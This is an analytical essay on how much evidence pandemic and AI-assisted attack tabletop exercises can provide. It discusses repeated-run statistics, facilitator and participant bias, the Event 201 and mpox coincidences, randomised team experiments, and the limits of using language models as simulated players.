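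Organisations may refuse to take part if they expect to look bad, for example if the press could report that a company left a warning unanswered. Organisers can give each participant its own response times in private and publish only the spread across the group, which removes most of the risk for one health department among 40. This doesn't protect the FBI or CDC, whose results would be recognisable because there is only one of each. For these agencies, the participants could agree before the exercise on what the organisers will publish and when, so that nobody can withdraw a result after seeing it. Some agencies will decline on those terms. The organisers should then publish whom they invited and who took part, since an exercise without the FBI can't show how quickly the FBI responds.

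## How much weight can an exercise bear as evidence?

If an exercise log shows that a warning took nine days to reach the FBI, then such a delay is possible. But it happened once, in an invented emergency, with whoever was on duty, so the log doesn't show how often it would happen in a real attack. The best thinking on that question comes from wargaming, a kind of interactive simulation that militaries have long used to examine strategy. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues note in *Next-generation wargames* that others have applied the method to elections and supply chains.

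### What a single exercise can show

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative". A game can show what might happen and suggest possible causes, but somebody still has to judge whether the lesson applies elsewhere. Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, contrasts war, which has too many unknowns to calculate reliably, with bridge building, where engineers can trust their calculations because they know the formulas and the materials.

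Some lessons do not need such caution. In one game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to ask formally for federal help in a disaster, which is true whatever the scenario. Rubel also thinks researchers can treat records of communication much like experimental data. Officers in a wargame really do send each other messages, some of which arrive late, even though the fleet is imaginary.

Rubel gives far less weight to events in which people only talk, which insiders call BOGSATs, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". He adopts the analyst Peter Perla's definition of a wargame, in which players' decisions and the course of events affect each other. Most of the tabletop exercises on AI-assisted attacks would not meet that definition, because their designers fixed the course of the outbreak. They can still be worth holding, but their results are informed opinions and deserve the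 same weight as a good panel discussion.

An exercise cannot show how likely an attack is, because it assumes that one has happened. For example, the chance that terrorists release a virus and the police hear about it too late is the chance of a release multiplied by the chance that the police hear too late once it has happened. An exercise can inform only the second of these chances. Evidence about the first comes from sources such as intelligence on particular groups, past attempts and laboratory trials of what AI helps people do.

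### What repeating an exercise adds

If ten groups play the same scenario, the players in every group might fail to agree on who should ask an AI company for its records. If the true rate of this failure is *p*, the chance of seeing it in all ten runs is *p*¹⁰, which is below 5% when *p* is below 0.74. Ten failures in ten runs would therefore give 95% confidence that the true rate is above 74%.

| Number of runs | If it happens in every run, the true rate is above | If it never happens, the true rate is below |
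|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 26 | 89% | 11% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |

One run rules out very little. A single exception also weakens the evidence considerably, since nine failures in ten runs show only that the true failure rate is above about 61%. As the last column shows, a problem that never appears in ten runs could still arise a quarter of the time, so planners have reason to be cautious about a clean record.

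Repeating an exercise is a more efficient way to find gaps than to measure how often they occur. If a failure occurs in one response out of five, a single exercise has a 20% chance of showing it, while ten exercises have an 89% chance of showing it at least once.

These calculations count each run as one result, because people in the same room hear each other and one persuasive participant can change a dozen minds. Shenk and colleagues had 119 participants in their ten exercises on an AI-generated virus, which gives ten results. Counting 119 unanimous participants as separate results would overstate the evidence by putting the true rate above 97%. Organisers could get more evidence from the same people by asking each to write down an answer before the discussion starts.

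Rubel is wary of counting how often a result occurs across games. He describes a large military organisation that combined the results of many games and gave more weight to whatever came up most often. Its system mainly recorded the comments of senior experts, and because the same experts were invited repeatedly, their opinions gained "artificial weight". He also gives a hypothetical example of why adding up losses from different games would make no sense. Several ships of the same type sink in two games, but one game was designed to test whether the ships could survive, while in the other umpires sank them on purpose to see how headquarters handled the reports.

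His objection applies to counting shortages across Dark Winter, Atlantic Storm and Clade X, whose designers wrote the shortages into the scenarios. It applies much less to repeated runs of one scenario, which researchers plan to analyse together.

### When ten runs are worth fewer

The table assumes that the runs are independent, but they rarely are. Suppose that half of facilitators steer their groups towards closing borders and the other half steer them away. If one facilitator leads all ten sessions, there is an even chance that all ten groups will close the borders. With ten different facilitators, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Using a single scenario also makes the runs less independent, since every group reacts to the same story and list of options.

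Extra runs also add less evidence when the players are similar. Few organisers publish who took part, but Smith and colleagues did for their four runs of an exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere made up 12 of the 14 players in the first run and 11 of the 12 in the third, while the fourth had none. This variety is useful, but the team found some players through recommendations from people it had already invited and from RAND's own experts. It also made small changes to the scenario between runs, which probably improved the discussion but meant the runs were not exact repeats.

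All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, but almost any group would have, because the scenario hid the culprit in its first stage and the organisers asked players to consider the question. The result is therefore weak evidence of what officials worry about unprompted, even though four out of four would ordinarily put the true rate above 47%. In two of the runs, players chose to discuss how the public might react. That is better evidence, although two out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

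Organisers can make runs more independent by rotating facilitators, recruiting each group through a different organisation and writing several scenarios that lead to the same decision. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption, with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that advanced AI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could cope with. A finding that recurs across two scenarios and several kinds of player is stronger evidence than one from 26 runs of a single scenario. But the games' topic may explain some of the agreement, since players who have come to discuss an economic crisis caused by AI are likely to talk about jobs.

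### Organisers, guests and their defence

Many organisers hold exercises to get governments to act. NTI says it designed its 2021 exercise with the Munich Security Conference to draw leaders' attention to an "urgent need" for better pandemic defences. The topics it planned for discussion closely match the findings it reported.

| What NTI designed the exercise to let players discuss | What NTI reported as a key finding |
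|---|---|
| Early assessment of pandemic risks, and timely warning | Global detection, assessment and warning are weak |
| What should trigger a national response | Governments need response plans built around triggers |
| Oversight of biological research that could be misused | The governance of such research has gaps |
| International funding for preparedness | Preparedness has too little funding |

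NTI defends exercises as an effective way to make senior leaders aware of biological risks and to encourage new ideas. It states this aim openly, and a short meeting of busy people needs an agenda. The organisers may also have picked those four subjects because experts already knew they were weak points. This is all reasonable, but because the organisers chose the subjects in advance, the exercise cannot show that these four gaps matter more than those left off the agenda.

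An organiser could also determine what an exercise recommends by choosing whom to invite. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of an exercise about a race with China to build advanced AI. Participants who worried most about falling behind recommended speeding up American work or countering China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

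Organisers reply that they invite people for their knowledge, and that few people are experts on both AI and national security. Smith and colleagues deliberately mixed technical specialists with officials from other fields and from many agencies. This is a good defence against the charge of choosing participants who already agree, but well-informed people may still share the same assumptions. If organisers asked players for their views before the exercise and published the spread of answers, readers could judge how much the scenario changed anyone's mind.

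The hosts also usually write the findings. At RAND, analysts who watched the discussion identify the issues on which decisions depended. Because they were watching, they can tell a serious proposal from a joke. RAND has its reports peer-reviewed, but in this case the two reviewers whom Smith and colleagues thank were also from RAND. Outsiders could check the analysts' choices if organisers published anonymised notes. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, is building an open archive of wargames and their data.

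Hosts can also leave out a result they dislike. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy rehearsed its plan in a wargame. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding the island, and the battle went roughly that way. According to Rubel, the planners seem to have ignored the question because it would have ruined a plan that depended on surprise. He doubts that contractors would do much better, since they hope for another contract, and prefers independent staff whom the sponsor cannot fire.

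Finally, players know the emergency is invented, and Rubel finds that they tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality. Nobody will die, no subordinate objects to a risky order, and the game ends before the consequences arrive. A player acting as a health minister might quarantine a city without thinking about the next election. In Crimson Contagion, by contrast, officials were too cautious about what the government would spend, so organisers can't simply correct for boldness.

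Rubel argues that a simplified game can be clearer than a realistic one if it keeps the parts that matter for its purpose. This is a strong defence of exercises that test whether messages reach the right people, but a weak one for exercises that test whether a minister would dare to close the schools, because Rubel's players don't face the pressure that such an exercise is meant to study.

### Event 201, monkeypox and the problem of coincidence

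Event 201, a coronavirus exercise, took place in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation as partners. Snopes' *Did Health Experts ‘Predict’ New Coronavirus Could Kill 65 Million People?* describes how news stories in January 2020, when a real coronavirus was spreading in China, presented the exercise's 65 million fictional deaths as a forecast. Others concluded that the organisers had planned the pandemic. Secret plotters would have been unlikely to show the whole event live to the public, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Players for Event 201, a pandemic exercise, include global business leaders* (2019) had announced it would.

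The same thing happened with monkeypox, now called mpox. In NTI's exercise of March 2021, which had 19 participants, terrorists released an engineered strain in the fictional country of Brinia on 15 May 2022. Britain told WHO about two real cases on 13 May 2022. Science Feedback's *Monkeypox outbreak triggers conspiracy theories on social media* describes videos that treated the exercise as proof of a plot and linked it to Event 201. The American broadcaster Glenn Beck discussed the exercise on 23 May, in a show that gained over 120,000 views on YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Next Pandemic*. He had also given a segment to Event 201 in 2020.

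The scenario and the outbreak had little in common beyond the disease and the date. The fictional virus resisted vaccines and caused more than three billion cases and 270 million deaths in 18 months. The real virus was a known West African strain, genetically very similar to the virus that travellers had carried out of Nigeria in 2018 and 2019. NTI called the timing "purely a coincidence" and said it had chosen monkeypox from options that its expert advisers offered, partly because it differed from the virus behind Covid-19.

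The claim that the organisers showed remarkable foresight is not much better supported than the conspiracy theory. Designers choose from a fairly short list of diseases that specialists already worry about. Nigeria had been dealing with monkeypox since 2017, and Britain and the United States had found cases in 2021. A match between an exercise and a later outbreak therefore shows that the specialists' list was sensible, which readers could judge from the list itself.

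People also remember the exercises that resembled later outbreaks and forget the rest. NTI's exercises with the Munich conference used plague in 2019, influenza in 2020 and Akhmeta virus, a relative of smallpox, in 2022, and nobody credits those with foresight. If each of the 74 joint exercises that the US Government Accountability Office counted for 2009 to 2019 had only an independent one-in-fifty chance of resembling a real outbreak within the following year, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did.

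Dougherty's *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames* makes a better case for foresight. He argues that games before Covid-19 often "eerily predicted" events and the obstacles governments then faced, and regrets that nobody used them. Predicting the obstacles is more impressive than choosing the virus. However, shortages and muddled leadership are likely in any severe pandemic, and the exercises also missed some of the worst failures, such as the lack of tests. To demonstrate foresight, organisers would have to write down probabilities in advance, for events specific enough that the forecasts could turn out wrong, and publish the whole record.

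Organisers can make coincidences with real outbreaks less damaging by labelling the events in a scenario "day 1" or "day 30" instead of using calendar dates. The 2025 Munich scenario used calendar dates again, starting in July 2026. An engineered outbreak that month would have set off the same rumours just when officials needed the public to trust them.

### Experiments and real outbreaks

An experiment can show whether a particular fact changes what people decide, which a series of identical runs cannot. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. They randomly varied what each team learned about the accuracy of a new AI weapon and the training of its crew, and later whether China wanted to escalate. The teams' decisions changed with China's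 behaviour, but the researchers found no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training.

That second result is weaker than it sounds. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, researchers would usually notice if the share of teams making a choice rose from 50% to nearly 90%, but they would often miss a rise to 70%.

The same method would suit a suspected attack. Organisers could tell half the teams that the police consider an attack "possible" and the other half that they consider it "likely", then compare how many teams warn the public. This would take dozens of teams, and too few ministers are available to fill them. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues argue for collecting data from large numbers of human players because real international crises are too rare to supply enough. In an attack exercise, most players would have to be students or junior officials, whose choices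 may differ from a minister's, so a few groups of senior people should play the same version as a check.

Studies of real outbreaks avoid most of these problems, since nobody invents the disease or selects the participants. Real outbreaks also have causes that an exercise designer would not have thought to include. Rubel, drawing on the military theorist Clausewitz, points out that a historian can learn from the result of a real battle even without being able to explain all of it. In a game, the unexplained part comes only from a roll of the dice or an umpire's decision.

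Real deliberate outbreaks are very rare, but researchers can study much of the response through ordinary outbreaks, such as measles clusters, and use exercises for the steps that those lack, such as a request to an AI company. In War on the Rocks, Bartels, a designer of national security games, recommends a similar combination of games, models and exercises, so that each method covers what the others miss.

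### AI systems as players

If too few ministers can take part, organisers could ask AI systems to play them. A language model can play a whole cabinet and repeat a scenario a thousand times overnight. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with their Taiwan scenario, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams with the same backgrounds as the human players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

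The simulated players had little real argument with each other, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious fault in a stand-in for a crisis meeting, where much of the interest is in who disagrees with whom. The models tested are long out of date, so the figures don't describe current ones, but newer research has found related problems.

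*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) tested AI agents on the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customers' demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up a supply chain. Hospitals that over-order masks in an epidemic can cause the same effect. The paper reports that the agents reproduced the effect but were far less erratic than people. Sharing information steadied the orders of every AI group, whereas studies of people have had mixed results. The paper treats this clearer signal as an advantage, but it is a danger for a response planner, because the simulation would suggest that sharing stock data will calm panic ordering when the evidence from people is uncertain.

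A simulation can also match the behaviour of a group without matching that of the individuals in it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that AI agents could match how cooperation in a human group rose and fell over time without following the rules people use to respond to their neighbours. Such a simulation might fit past behaviour but fail when a new policy changes the circumstances.

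In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. The paper concludes that such simulations are a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) replays published experiments with AI agents and checks whether they show the same effects as the human participants, and at the same size. Exercise organisers could do the same by having 20 human groups play a scenario first and comparing the AI's choices with theirs. A match would justify cautious use of the AI on small variations of that scenario, but not on a completely different emergency. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) cites growing evidence that current agents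 do not adequately match the behaviour of the people they represent.

Running one model many times does not help here. If it makes the same choice in all 1,000 runs, the formula gives a true rate above 99.7%, but only for that model. These runs are like 1,000 sessions with the same facilitator and the same players.

AI players are more useful for testing an exercise beforehand than for replacing it. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to test a study's design before people take it. An exercise team could similarly run its scenario a hundred times with AI players to find an inject that makes no sense or a clue that gives away the culprit. This would work just as well if the AI players made different decisions from a real minister.

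An AI system in an exercise does not need to resemble a person when the exercise is testing the system itself. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) distinguishes research that uses AI to learn about people, which has to show that the two behave alike, from research on how AI itself behaves. Health departments may well rely on AI tools to summarise cases and draft advice in an outbreak. An exercise that includes those tools tests them directly, and its organisers can repeat that part as often as they like.
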